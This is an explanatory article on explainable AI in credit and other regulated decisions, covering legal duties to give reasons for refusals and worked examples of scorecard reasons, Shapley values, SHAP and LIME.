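# Explainable AI in regulated decisions: why regulators require explanations and when these cost accuracy

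## What regulators mean by an explanation, and why they ask for one

Explainable AI is a set of methods for explaining why a statistical or machine-learning model produced a particular output, or how the model behaves in general. These methods matter most where organisations use models to make decisions about people or to measure risk, such as when banks score loan applicants, insurers set premiums, or hospitals rank patients by their risk of death. Many laws and supervisors require these organisations to explain the results, but the requirements differ in who receives the explanation and what it must contain. Many practitioners also believe that the models hardest to explain predict best, in which case requiring explanations may reduce accuracy.

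### One refused loan

In July 2015 a man in his thirties from a thinly populated part of Finland tried to buy building materials online on credit, and the lender, Svea Ekonomi, turned him down. When he asked why, the company first said that it didn't owe him a justification, and then that it had based the decision on a score from an outside service. *Finnish Credit Score Ruling raises Questions about Discrimination*, published by the non-profit AlgorithmWatch, recounts that Finland's Non-Discrimination Ombudsman investigated for more than a year to establish how he had been assessed. The man had no record of missed payments, so the service had scored him on his place of residence, sex, age and mother tongue, and nobody had looked at his income. He would have got the loan if he had been a woman or a Swedish speaker.

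Three parties have reason to ask about a decision like this one. The applicant wants to know what counted against him, in words he can use, and whether he can do anything about it. The lender's validators, who independently check that a model is sound and fit for its use, need to know whether points for language or residence predict missed payments at all, and whether they will still do so among next year's applicants. A supervisor wants to know whether the criteria are lawful for every customer, and whether anyone at the firm has checked. Finland's financial supervisor, FIN-FSA (2026), reported in April that some lenders had still not assessed whether the criteria in their scoring models comply with equality law.

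One of these parties can get a satisfactory explanation while another gets none. In November 2019 a technology entrepreneur complained on Twitter that the new Apple Card had offered him a credit limit 20 times his wife's, although the couple filed joint tax returns, and that customer service could not tell him why. The New York State Department of Financial Services investigated Goldman Sachs, the bank behind the card, and published its findings in *Report on Apple Card Investigation* (2021). For everyone who had complained to the department, the bank could tell it which factors lay behind the decision, such as credit score, debts, income and missed payments. The customers had not been given these explanations, partly because US law required the bank to give reasons when it denied credit but not when it set a low limit.

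### What the explanations are for

The most familiar purpose of an explanation is to let a person contest a decision. In September 2025, Hamburg's data protection authority (HmbBfDI) announced a 492,000 euro fine against a financial firm in its *Zwischenbilanz 2025* (2025). The firm's algorithm had rejected credit card applications from several customers with good credit standing, and the firm did not adequately explain why when they asked. Without the reasons, a customer cannot easily contest a rejection because she does not know which figure or rule to dispute.

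Correcting wrong data is a narrower aim, and sometimes a single fact is enough for it. In February 2011 Sergio Ramirez went to buy a car, and the dealer's credit check wrongly flagged him as being on a US Treasury list of people with whom American companies may not do business. The family bought the car in his wife's name, according to the Federalist Society's summary of the lawsuit that followed. Ramirez complained to TransUnion, which had supplied the credit report. TransUnion first sent him two mailings that again called his name a "potential match", according to SCOTUSblog, and eventually removed the alert. He could pursue the error because he knew which entry had caused the trouble, and he didn't need to know how TransUnion matched names.

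Explanations can also expose discrimination, most clearly in the case of the Finnish loan. Once the ombudsman knew the inputs, the unequal treatment was plain. In March 2018 Finland's National Non-Discrimination and Equality Tribunal prohibited the practice and backed its order with a conditional fine of 100,000 euros. In a statement carried by Equinet, the network of European equality bodies, the ombudsman's office called this the first legal decision on discrimination in automated lending and added that the procedure itself was not exceptional. The same lender also applied an upper age limit. After a separate complaint, Finland's Data Protection Ombudsman ruled against it and ordered the company to tell the complainant what logic its system used (EDPB, *The Data Protection Ombudsman ordered Svea Ekonomi to correct its practices*, 2019).

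The Finnish discrimination was easy to see because sex and language were inputs. Explanations are much less useful for detecting discrimination when a model never receives an applicant's sex but still treats women worse through inputs that look neutral. For this or a similar reason, the New York State Department of Financial Services went beyond the bank's list of factors and ran a regression on data from nearly 400,000 applicants. It found similar outcomes for men and women with equivalent credit characteristics, and no violation of fair lending law. The statistical test is stronger evidence of whether a model treats women worse than any number of individual explanations, and a regulator could run it on a model that nobody understands.

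A firm also needs explanations itself, to check that a model is sound. *Equifax settles complaint of coding error impacting scores*, in National Mortgage News, reports that some scoring models at Equifax, a large US credit bureau, used a fixed date instead of the current one for three weeks. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB, 2025) held in a January order that the coding error had sent lenders inaccurate scores, and put the number of people affected at several hundred thousand. Such errors are hard to notice because a model that counts the months since a borrower's last missed payment will still produce plausible scores with the wrong date. Somebody who can see which inputs produced a score, and can compare them with the borrower's file, at least has a chance of noticing the error.

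Finally, an explanation helps outsiders to hold someone accountable. Svea Ekonomi's second answer to its customer was, in effect, that another company's system had done the scoring. FIN-FSA does not accept that answer from banks, which are responsible for the lawfulness of their credit decisions whether they use their own methods or buy in a score. *AI RMF 1.0*, a voluntary framework for managing AI risk from the US standards agency NIST, treats transparency as a precondition of accountability. A bank that cannot explain how a purchased score was produced is badly placed to answer for it, and this situation is common. *Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the Financial Stability Institute at the Bank for International Settlements, cites a 2024 survey of British financial firms in which half the respondents had only a partial understanding of the AI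 they used, because it came from outside suppliers.

### Kinds of model and kinds of explanation

A model is interpretable if a person can read and follow its structure. The standard example in lending is a points scorecard, which gives applicants points for things like a clean payment record or a long-held account and approves anyone above a threshold. Short decision trees are also interpretable, as are generalised additive models, which add up one curve per input. An interpretable model can still be secret or unlawful. The service that scored the Finnish applicant seems to have used something close to a scorecard, since it gave each group points according to how common bad credit records were in it. The arithmetic was simple, but the applicant did not know how he had been scored because the company did not tell him.

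A black-box model is too complex for a person to follow from input to output, even if they can see every number in it. Neural networks are black boxes, and so are gradient-boosted trees, which add up the results of hundreds of small decision trees and have long been the standard choice for tabular data. The difficulty is partly due to human limits. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues cite research finding that people can understand only up to about seven rules or nodes. They also warn against treating explainability as a yes-or-no question, since a supervisor may well conclude that a model is explainable "to a certain extent".

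Explanations also differ in scope. A local explanation covers one decision, and a global explanation covers the model's behaviour as a whole. Customers mostly need local explanations, while developers, validators and regulators are more concerned with global ones. In one case, a Berlin bank gave a customer only a thin global explanation when he asked why his credit card application had been rejected automatically. He had a high regular income and a good score from Germany's main credit bureau. According to the law firm MTR Legal, the bank described its scoring method in general terms and did not address his application. Berlin's data protection authority fined the bank 300,000 euros for refusing to give him comprehensible reasons, as the city's notice *Data protection supervisor imposes 550,000 euros in fines* reports.

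With an interpretable model, both kinds of explanation can come straight from the model. With a black-box model, they have to be post hoc, meaning that a separate method produces them after the model has given its output. Shapley values, for example, divide the output among the inputs, and a counterfactual explanation gives a change in the inputs that would have changed the decision. Another method, LIME, makes many small changes to the inputs of a single case, records the black-box model's outputs, and fits a simple model to them. The simple model approximates the black-box model for cases close to the original. Broniatowski (2021), in *Psychological Foundations of Explainability and Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, reproduces a well-known example in which LIME showed that an image classifier had relied on the snow in the background when it labelled a husky as a wolf, a finding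 that a developer can act on.

An explanation is faithful if it matches what the model actually computed, which post hoc methods do not guarantee. According to the law firm Wiley's note *Can AI Explain Itself?*, a NIST draft made faithfulness one of four principles for explainable systems, under the name "accuracy". Pérez-Cruz and colleagues note that post hoc explanations may misrepresent the model's decision, change drastically when the input changes a little, or look plausible while misleading the reader. There is also no agreed measure of whether an explanation is correct.

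Suppose a lender tells an applicant that the model rejected her because her debts were too high, when her postcode had lowered her score. She pays off the debts, applies again and is rejected again. A validator who reads the same explanation approves the model because it looks sensible, and the supervisor misses what may be discrimination by neighbourhood. All three would have been better off knowing that no reliable explanation existed.

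### Conflicting official definitions

Official texts define explainability and interpretability differently. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues define explainability as the extent to which someone can explain to a human why a model produced its output, and interpretability as the extent to which a human can understand the model's inner workings (the "how"). NIST reverses the terms. It uses explainability for the mechanisms underlying a system's operation (the "how") and interpretability for what the output means to the user in context (the "why").

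Broniatowski, in a paper NIST published, illustrates the American usage with a car's "check engine" light. The explanation is that the car's software detected irregularities in the fuel flow. The interpretation is that the driver should take the car to a mechanic. He also quotes the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, who uses the terms in yet another way. She calls a model interpretable if its form obeys constraints that make it useful or true to its field, and "explainable" if it is a black box with a second model added afterwards to explain it.

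A rule requiring credit models to be "interpretable", without defining the term, would exclude most neural networks under the Financial Stability Institute's definition. Under NIST's, a lender might keep its neural network and comply by clearly explaining what the score means for the applicant. Regulators' definitions of explainability vary too. US banking agencies have defined it as how an AI approach uses inputs to produce outputs, which suits a validator, while the OECD's AI principles start from what the people affected can understand.

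From here on, an explanation means an account, given to a person, of why a model produced a particular output or how it behaves in general. A model is "interpretable" only if a person can read and follow its own structure. This usage is close to the Financial Stability Institute's.

### Accuracy, and the claimed trade-off

To know how much requiring explanations reduces accuracy, we need a measure of how well a model predicts. The usual measure in credit is the AUC ("area under the curve"), the probability that the model ranks a random defaulter as riskier than a random non-defaulter.

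In a simple example, a model estimates default risk for five past borrowers. The two who defaulted had estimated risks of 60% and 30%, and the three who repaid had estimated risks of 40%, 20% and 10%. There are six ways to pair a defaulter with a repayer. The defaulter at 60% ranks above all three repayers, and the defaulter at 30% ranks above all but the repayer at 40%. The model therefore ranks five of the six pairs correctly, and its AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Random guessing would score 0.5 on average, and a model that ranked every defaulter above every repayer would score 1.

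The AUC depends only on the order of the risk estimates. If the model halved all five estimates, the AUC would stay at 0.83, but the lender would expect half as many defaults. Such a change is tolerable when a bank only wants to pick the safer applicants, but much less so when it uses the estimates to set prices or decide how much capital to hold.

Pérez-Cruz and colleagues share the common view that advanced models can predict better but are often harder to explain, as does the European Banking Authority in a 2023 report that they cite. If this view is right, a rule that demands explanations forces a firm to use a less accurate model whenever nobody can explain the most accurate one. A lender will then refuse some people who would have repaid and lend to some who will not.

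Pérez-Cruz and colleagues want supervisors to recognise this trade-off openly. Supervisors could start by requiring a firm's developers to justify a complex model by showing how far it outperforms simpler ones. More boldly, they could let firms use a model that falls somewhat short of the explanation standard if it performs clearly and significantly better and the firm adds safeguards such as frequent testing and human oversight. The paper also cites a dissenting view from Canada's banking supervisor and the Global Risk Institute, which pointed out in 2023 that complex models may not always predict better than interpretable ones.

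The argument that requiring explanations reduces accuracy needs evidence of a gap in AUC on the firm's own data, not just in published studies. The comparison must be with the best interpretable model that could be built, which may be much better than the scorecard already in use. If the rule accepts a post hoc explanation, and that explanation is faithful enough for its purpose, the firm keeps its black-box model and loses no accuracy. Explanations may also improve predictions when they help someone find a fault like the frozen date at Equifax.

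These are empirical questions, and the answers may differ for credit cards, bank capital and hospital patients. The basic test is to train both kinds of model on the same past cases and compare their AUC on cases not used in training.

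## Credit refusals in the United States: the duty to state reasons

Since March 1977, US lenders have had to give reasons when they refuse credit. The duty comes from the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA), which Congress passed in October 1974 to stop lenders from discriminating by sex or marital status. In March 1976 Congress extended the ban to race, colour, religion, national origin, age and income from public assistance. The same amendments, now in Title 15 of the U.S. Code, added a right for refused applicants to receive a statement of reasons, which took effect a year later.

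Congress required lenders to state reasons for two purposes, according to the CFPB (2024), which cites the Senate report on the 1976 amendments and a 1983 appeals court decision. The first was to prevent discrimination and make it easier to find. A loan officer who turns a woman down because she is divorced has to give her some other reason in writing, which she can check against the facts. The second was to inform applicants so that they can improve their credit standing or get the lender to correct a mistake.

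### What the notice must contain

A lender has 30 days after receiving a complete application to tell the applicant its decision. If it takes "adverse action", it must either state its reasons at once or tell her that she has 60 days to ask for them. Adverse action includes refusing credit, revoking it, and declining to grant it in substantially the amount or on substantially the terms requested. It also includes worsening the terms of an existing account, unless the lender does the same to all or nearly all accounts of that class. The letter lenders send in these cases is called an adverse action notice.

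A card applicant who doesn't request a specific limit and receives a low one seems to fall outside this definition, because the bank hasn't refused anything she asked for. This is probably why the bank behind the Apple Card did not have to give customers reasons for their limits.

The statute requires "specific reasons" and leaves the details to Regulation B, which the Federal Reserve Board wrote and the CFPB took over in 2011. Section 1002.9 requires lenders to state the principal reasons for a refusal. A lender cannot simply cite its internal standards or tell the applicant that she failed to reach the qualifying score. Svea Ekonomi told its Finnish customer that an outside service had scored him, which would not have met this requirement.

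As of August 2026, the CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, the official commentary on this section, lets lenders give little detail about their reasons. It sets no fixed number of reasons but says that more than four are unlikely to help the applicant, so four is the usual limit. The lender need not describe how or why a factor counted against the applicant. For example, it may write "length of residence" without saying that she had lived at her address for too short a time.

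The commentary is much stricter about accuracy. The reasons must describe factors the lender actually considered or scored, and the lender may not leave out any principal reason. If a scoring system marked an applicant down for the age of her car, the lender must write "age of automobile", even if she cannot see how that relates to repaying a loan. Some lenders score an application first and then pass it to a loan officer. If an applicant passes the scoring but the officer refuses her, the lender must give her the officer's reasons, even if the score already took the same facts into account.

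The law therefore requires a local explanation that is faithful but may give very little detail. It need not include a counterfactual, so an applicant who reads "length of residence" does not learn whether another year at the same address would have been enough. The notice is more useful for correcting data, since an applicant who has lived at her address for twelve years can tell that the lender may have the wrong figure.

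Neither the statute nor the regulation requires an interpretable model. A lender may use gradient-boosted trees or a neural network if it can accurately identify the principal reasons for each refusal, and the commentary accepts several methods of selecting them. The duty therefore reduces accuracy only if the lender cannot identify the true reasons for refusals by its most accurate model.

### The key factors behind a credit score

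Lenders often rely on a report or score from a credit bureau. If a refusal is based even partly on one, a second statute applies, the Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA). It requires the lender to give the applicant any credit score it used and the bureau's name and contact details. The lender must also tell her that the bureau did not make the decision and cannot explain it, that she has 60 days to get a free copy of the report, and that she can dispute any errors in it.

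The lender must send the "key factors" that lowered the applicant's score along with the score itself. The FCRA defines these as all the relevant elements or reasons that adversely affected that applicant's score, in order of their effect. The list is generally limited to four factors, but a fifth is allowed if one of them is the number of inquiries, meaning requests from firms to see the applicant's credit report.

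The reasons a lender gives under ECOA explain its own decision, so they can differ from the key factors behind the bureau's score. Suppose an applicant's score is a little below average, mainly because of high card balances. The lender combines the score with other information in its own model and rejects her, mostly because she started her job last month. Her key factor is the card balances, but the principal reason for the refusal is her length of employment, which she could not learn from the key factors alone.

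For this reason, under the commentary, a lender does not satisfy ECOA by sending the key factors or by disclosing only that it consulted a credit report. If the lender refused the applicant because her report showed missed payments, it has to give her delinquent debts as the reason.

The FCRA covers some decisions that ECOA does not. Employers, landlords and insurers must also send FCRA notices when they act on a consumer report. Even when a lender grants a loan, it must usually send the borrower a notice with her credit score and the key factors behind it if it used a consumer report to set terms materially worse than the best terms a substantial proportion of its customers get. A borrower who accepts an expensive loan may have no adverse action to ask about under ECOA, so this notice may be the only explanation she receives.

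### Complex models and the withdrawn circulars

In May 2022, the CFPB stated in *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) that a lender must give its reasons for refusing someone credit even if its algorithm is too complex for it to identify those reasons accurately. The duty is the same for black-box models and for technology that lenders do not understand well enough to comply. A lender therefore cannot lawfully use a model to refuse people if it cannot identify the reasons for the refusals, however high the model's AUC.

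In Circular 2023-03, released in September 2023, the CFPB addressed lenders that give inaccurate reasons. Regulation B's sample forms for adverse action include a checklist of common reasons, whose standard phrases are called reason codes, and a space for others. A lender does not comply if it ticks the nearest phrase on the list when the real reason is something else. It must change the form or write the real reason in the space.

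In one of the circular's examples, an algorithm rejects an applicant because of her profession. The stated reason "income insufficient for amount of credit requested" would probably be inadequate, even if the lender believes that her profession predicts her future income. In another example, a lender cuts a customer's credit limit because of where she shops. "Purchasing history" would probably be too vague, and the lender may have to disclose the type of shop, its location or the goods she bought. In 2008 the Federal Trade Commission alleged that the card company CompuCredit had used such data, reducing credit lines partly because customers had shopped at places such as pawn shops and night clubs.

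The CFPB also pointed out that exact reasons matter more because the lender need not explain how a factor relates to the decision. An applicant can work out for herself why missed payments counted against her, but she cannot work out that purchases at a night club did so if the notice refers only to her purchasing history.

On 12 May 2025 the CFPB withdrew 67 guidance documents, including both circulars. In its notice, *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025), it did not dispute the content of any of them. It said it was doing so because its policy was now not to issue guidance, and it promised to consider reinstating some of the documents.

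The withdrawal changed the law very little. The circulars were general statements of policy and imposed no legal requirements of their own on lenders. The duty to give specific reasons is in the statute, which has no exception for complicated models, and the CFPB cannot repeal a statute. The official notes to the sample forms already banned ticking the nearest phrase, and the "age of automobile" example was in the commentary. The examples about professions and shopping habits have lost their official backing, so a lender can now argue somewhat more easily that "purchasing history" is specific enough.

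The duty also survived the larger revision of Regulation B that followed in 2026. The National Consumer Law Center (NCLC), a non-profit that publishes manuals for consumer lawyers, strongly opposes that revision, but its *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* lists the section on adverse action notices among the parts left unchanged.

### The 2026 rule on discrimination

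The revision to Regulation B changed what counts as discrimination, and so how an applicant or a regulator can use a stated reason. The regulation had long recognised disparate treatment, or treating applicants differently because of their race, sex or another protected characteristic. It had also recognised disparate impact, where a seemingly neutral rule disadvantages a protected group without adequate justification.

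Suppose a lender refuses everyone who has lived at their address for less than two years, and this excludes many more Black applicants than white ones. Under the old commentary the policy could be unlawful even if nobody intended the result. The lender could defend it by showing a legitimate business need that it could not reasonably meet as well with a policy whose effects were less unequal. This "effects test" had been in the regulation since 1977.

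The CFPB removed the effects test from Regulation B in a final rule published on 22 April 2026 and in force since 21 July. The CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026) states that ECOA does not provide for the test. Under the new text, neutral criteria are unlawful only if they serve as proxies for a protected characteristic and were designed or applied with the intention of helping or harming people on that basis. The CFPB also deleted a warning that neutral factors in credit scoring systems could be challenged under the test. Most of the roughly 64,500 comments on the proposal opposed it, but the CFPB adopted it unchanged.

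The rule makes the notices less useful against discrimination, because the reasons on them nearly always look neutral. A lawyer or regulator who saw "length of residence" on many refusals could once have asked for the figures by race and, if the gap was wide, required the lender to justify using that factor. Now they must also show that the lender intended to favour or disadvantage a group, and the notice is little help with that because the lender need not say why the factor counted. The notices are as useful as before for informing applicants and correcting errors, and they still make it harder for a lender to use a protected characteristic openly.

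The Bureau's main argument is about ECOA's wording. In 2015 the Supreme Court held that the Fair Housing Act covers disparate impact. The Court relied largely on the act's ban on actions that "otherwise make unavailable" a dwelling because of race, a phrase about consequences. ECOA forbids discrimination "on the basis of" race, sex and other characteristics, and the Bureau finds no comparable phrase in it. The Federal Reserve Board relied only on congressional committee reports when it adopted the effects test, and in the Bureau's view such reports cannot make up for the missing words.

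Critics answer that the reports are explicit. The Senate report on the 1976 amendments, which also created the right to reasons, states that courts and agencies could consider the effects of a creditor's practices. It cites *Griggs v. Duke Power*, the 1971 employment case that is the source of the effects test. NCLC adds that the Supreme Court used the words "on the basis of" in *Griggs*, and that regulators of both parties read ECOA this way for 50 years.

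Opponents of the rule also point out that the Supreme Court held in 2015 that a second section of the Fair Housing Act covers disparate impact. That section, on home loans and similar transactions, has no phrase about consequences and reads much like ECOA. The CFPB replies that the section has an exemption for property appraisers that would be pointless if the section covered only intentional discrimination, and that ECOA has no exemption that works this way.

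The Supreme Court has never decided whether ECOA covers disparate impact. Two federal appeals courts have found that it does, though the Supreme Court later vacated one of those judgments on other grounds, and two more have assumed so without deciding. Both readings are defensible. The outcome probably depends on how much weight judges give to committee reports, and in recent decisions the Supreme Court has given priority to the statutory text.

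The Bureau also objects to the effects test on practical grounds. It argues that lenders who fear lawsuits over unequal results may start to consider race or sex when designing their policies, which it views as contrary to ECOA and possibly to the Constitution. They may also avoid new methods that would widen access to credit. For AI in particular, the Bureau argues that liability for disparate impact could burden developers and users, and so hold back models that would let lenders approve more people.

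Consumer groups, state attorneys general and members of Congress think AI makes the effects test more necessary, because intent is hard to prove when a lender uses a model to decide. The Bureau's answer, that proxies and pretexts for discrimination remain unlawful, does not really address this problem. A machine-learning model can find a combination of inputs that closely tracks race because that combination predicted default in past data. Nobody at the lender designed the model to disadvantage anyone, so the lender lacks the intent that the new text requires. The Bureau accepts that some neutral policies with unequal effects will now escape liability, and attributes this to Congress's choice of words.

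The CFPB will no longer use disparate impact to enforce ECOA, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Fair Lending Enforcement Curbed Under Trump CFPB's Final Rule* (2026). On 1 May 2026 it issued another rule, summarised in the CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002*, that drops the reasons for refusals from the data lenders must report on small-business loans. The Bureau wanted to spare lenders unnecessary compliance costs. But the reasons for thousands of refusals, combined with data on the applicants, could have revealed patterns that applicants can't see in their own letters.

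### What lenders still have to consider

Lenders cannot safely stop testing their models for unequal effects. The law firm Husch Blackwell notes in *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* that courts have the final word on what ECOA means, and that private plaintiffs can still ask them to reject the Bureau's reading. The Fair Housing Act still covers disparate impact in mortgages, and some state laws cover it in other loans. According to NCLC, New York's Department of Financial Services has reminded lenders that a credit decision with a disparate impact may be unlawful in that state. The National Fair Housing Alliance has also sued to have the federal rule set aside, and its case was pending in the summer of 2026.

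Some lenders had asked the CFPB to confirm that they could keep estimating the demographic make-up of their applicants to run such tests. The CFPB declined, saying that the guidance would be too detailed for a regulation and that the agency has no authority over the other laws.

In *Fed's AI Warning Puts Banks' Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026), PYMNTS reported in November on a warning associated with Michael Barr, a Federal Reserve governor, that the rent and employment records lenders feed into these models can act as proxies for unfair lending. If a lender used these records without considering race or sex, the new Regulation B would not treat the result as discrimination.

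An applicant's right to an explanation of her rent history depends on where the lender got it. If it came in a consumer report, the FCRA entitles her to the name of the agency that supplied the report, a free copy and a chance to dispute errors. If the lender got it by asking her landlord, the FCRA only lets her request the nature of the information, in writing and within 60 days. In either case, ECOA requires the lender to name her rent history if it was a principal reason for the refusal, but not to tell her what was wrong with it.

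## How a lender computes the reasons it states, worked with numbers

A lender needs a way to rank the factors in its model before it can name the principal reasons for a refusal, such as rent history. With a points scorecard, it can rank them using only subtraction. But it has to decide whom to compare the applicant with, and this choice can change the reasons it gives her.

### Reasons from a scorecard

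Suppose a lender's scorecard has four factors, and more points mean lower risk. An applicant gets 20 points for card utilisation (how much of her credit limit she uses), 15 for the time since her last missed payment, 22 for the age of her accounts and 10 for recent inquiries. Her total of 67 is too low, so the lender rejects her application.

The CFPB's commentary on Regulation B describes two acceptable ways to select the reasons. In both, the lender picks the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average for that factor. The lender can use the average of applicants whose total score was at or slightly above the pass mark, or the average of all applicants.

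| Factor | Her points | Average of those who just pass | Shortfall | Average of all applicants | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Card utilisation | 20 | 45 | 25 | 28 | 8 |
| Time since last missed payment | 15 | 35 | 20 | 39 | 24 |
| Age of accounts | 22 | 40 | 18 | 38 | 16 |
| Recent inquiries | 10 | 15 | 5 | 13 | 3 |

If the lender states two reasons, the first comparison gives utilisation and missed payments, and the second gives missed payments and age of accounts. Utilisation drops from first to third because heavy card use is common among applicants in general but much rarer among those who just pass.

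Both notices would be accurate and acceptable under the commentary, but they would not be equally useful to her. She could pay down her cards within a few months, but she can only wait for her accounts to age. A lender that stated four reasons would name every factor in this example either way, but many real scorecards have ten or more factors.

Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019), in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, point out that neither comparison uses the pass mark. Both find the applicant's greatest weaknesses, but fixing those may not have been the easiest way for her to get the loan. They also say that nobody outside the industry knows whether lenders use these two methods. The commentary also accepts any other method with "substantially similar" results, but does not define the phrase.

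Subtraction works here because a scorecard is additive, meaning that the points for one factor do not depend on the others. *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition* (Nair, Feng and colleagues, 2022), a paper from the bank Wells Fargo, explains that the same is true of a generalised additive model. An input's contribution is the height of its curve at the applicant's value minus the height at the comparison value. Once the lender has chosen a comparison, it can calculate the explanation exactly from the model.

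### Shapley values

The calculation is harder when inputs interact. For example, a model might have two yes-or-no inputs, low income and high debt. It estimates a default risk of 5% for applicants with neither, 8% for those with low income only, 10% for those with high debt only and 25% for those with both. The lender's cut-off is 12%, so it refuses an applicant who has both.

Her risk is 20 percentage points higher than that of someone with neither problem. The share we attribute to each problem depends on which we add first, and neither order is more correct. If we add low income first, it raises the risk by 3 points, from 5% to 8%, and high debt then adds 17. If we add high debt first, it adds 5 points and low income then adds 15.

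In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley solved a problem of the same form, how to divide the gains of a cooperative game among its players. His solution is to average over all the orders. Low income gets (3 + 15) / 2 = 9 points, and high debt gets (17 + 5) / 2 = 11 points, which add up to the 20 we wanted to explain. For a model with n inputs, the share of input i is:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

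The sum runs over every set S of inputs that does not contain i, and |S| is the number of inputs in S. v(S) is the model's output when the inputs in S have the applicant's values and the rest have the comparison values. The second bracket is therefore the change in output when input i also takes the applicant's value. The first bracket is the weight on that change, equal to the proportion of orderings of the inputs in which exactly those in S come before i. With two inputs, both weights are 1/2. Shapley proved that only this division meets a short list of reasonable conditions.

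In an additive model, an input contributes the same amount regardless of the order in which inputs are added, so its Shapley value equals the shortfall in the table above. The Shapley method therefore naturally extends the one the commentary describes, and a lender can fairly argue that it is "substantially similar".

The shares don't show that either lower debts or a higher income would have been enough for the lender to approve the applicant. With lower debts alone, her risk would have been 8%, and with a higher income alone, it would have been 10%. Both are below the cut-off. But someone who subtracts the shares from 25% gets 14% for lower debts and 16% for a higher income. Both of those are above the cut-off, so they would wrongly conclude that she had to fix both problems.

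### How SHAP and LIME approximate the calculation

An exact calculation needs the model's output for every combination of inputs. The number of combinations rises from four with two inputs to more than a million with 20. Nair and colleagues use "baseline Shapley", which compares the refused applicant with a single reference applicant, and they consider it practical for up to about 20 inputs.

SHAP, which Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee introduced in 2017, normally explains how a prediction differs from the model's average prediction. When an input is outside the set S, SHAP averages the output over values that the input takes in the data. Doing this for every combination of inputs is slow, so Kernel SHAP, which works with any model, runs only a sample of the combinations. Tree SHAP computes the sums much faster for tree models, including gradient-boosted trees, by using their branching structure.

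When LIME fits its simple formula to altered copies of the applicant, it gives the most weight to the copies closest to her. In the two-input example, it would give little weight to the distant case with neither problem. The fitted formula would then assign about 15 points to low income and 17 to high debt, compared with Shapley values of 9 and 11.

Those figures show that fixing either problem would have been enough, since 25 − 15 = 10 and 25 − 17 = 8, but they add up to 32 points when the difference to explain is only 20. LIME estimates what happens if one thing changes and the rest of her file stays the same, whereas the Shapley value divides up the whole difference. Nair and colleagues think LIME is unsuitable for credit refusals when the refused applicant and the reference applicant are far apart, because a straight line that fits well near one may fit badly near the other.

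### The choice of baseline

With a black-box model, the choice of comparison matters at least as much as it did for the scorecard. Sudjianto and Burakov (2026) measured its effect in *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*. They simulated credit bureau records, trained gradient-boosted trees on them and refused the riskiest 20% of applicants. In each of five runs, they took 400 refused applicants and compared each with 50 others who had just passed. They first drew the 50 at random from those just below the risk cut-off, then picked the 50 most similar to the refused applicant, as measured by the model's trees.

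The leading reason changed for 32% of the refused applicants when the comparison applicants changed. When the researchers kept the comparison applicants the same and replaced the trained model with the true risk formula, which they had written themselves, the leading reason changed for only about 7%. The lender's choice of comparison applicants therefore affected the leading reason far more than the errors in its model did.

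One of their simulated applicants was seriously behind on one account and was using 53% of a $30,809 card limit. The randomly drawn applicants also used 53% of their limits on average, but only about half had missed any payments. Compared with them, the applicant's missed payments were by far the largest reason, and card debt was not a reason at all. The 50 most similar applicants had all missed payments too, but used only 27% of their limits. Compared with this group, card debt was the largest reason and missed payments were a distant second. The researchers chose this case because the change in reasons was unusually large.

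The random comparison also produced an odd second reason, the age of her accounts. Her oldest account was more than 24 years old. The researchers had built the simulation so that, among people who use their cards heavily, those with newer accounts default less, and the model had learned this pattern. If she read only "age of accounts" on her notice, she would probably assume that the lender wanted an even longer history.

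Both comparisons use people who just passed, as the commentary suggests, but they disagree on the main reason for 32% of refusals. That disagreement makes "substantially similar" hard to apply. The 32% depends on the simulation and could be higher or lower among real applicants.

### Correlated inputs and instability

Credit data contain many inputs that measure nearly the same thing, and Shapley values split the credit among them. Nair and colleagues give an example from simulated credit card data with ten inputs. For one very risky applicant, three inputs about missed payments accounted for 31%, 29% and 17% of the difference from the reference applicant, and the age of her credit history for 27%. A lender that listed the top four would spend three of its reasons on the same problem. When the researchers treated the three as one group, missed payments accounted for 76% and credit age for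 30%. (The total exceeds 100% because other inputs counted in her favour.)

When inputs are correlated, the software can also create records that no real applicant could have. To compute v(S), it combines some of the applicant's values with some of the comparison's, and may pair one person's card balance with the other's limit and utilisation. The training data contained no such record, so the model's output for it may be meaningless. Sudjianto and Burakov avoid this by always taking balance, limit and utilisation from the same person. The lender then learns that card debt mattered, but not whether to write "balance too high" or "limit too low" in the notice.

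Another remedy is to average only over people who resemble the applicant on the inputs already in the set. This keeps the records realistic, but an input that the model ignores can then get a share just because it is correlated with others. In a simulation, Sudjianto and Burakov removed the direct effect of instalment debt on default, so a perfect model would ignore the debt. The debt's average share among refused applicants, computed this way, fell only from 0.129 to 0.116 in log odds (the logarithm of the odds of default). A lender using this version of SHAP could therefore name a factor that its system never scored, which the commentary forbids.

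Explanations can also be unstable. LIME and Kernel SHAP rely on random samples, so two runs for the same applicant can give slightly different shares, and two nearly tied factors may swap places. Using more samples reduces this problem. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) used 3,000 samples per applicant for a credit dataset with 20 inputs, after checking that more would not change the explanations much. They also cite earlier studies in which LIME and SHAP gave inconsistent and unstable explanations.

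Some instability comes from the model itself. A decision tree's output jumps at each threshold, so two nearly identical applicants can get different risk estimates. Nair and colleagues argue that a lender cannot justify such a jump to the applicant who gets the worse estimate. They accept that the jumps may be small when a model adds up many trees. They make the same objection to models that sort people into bands, as ordinary scorecards do, so the objection is not a reason to prefer a scorecard.

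### When explanation methods disagree

Krishna and colleagues studied how often methods give different explanations of the same prediction, and what people do about it. They first interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies who regularly used explanation methods. Twenty-two said they almost always used more than one method on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. To the data scientists, disagreement meant that the methods picked different top factors, ranked them differently, or differed on whether a factor raised or lowered the prediction.

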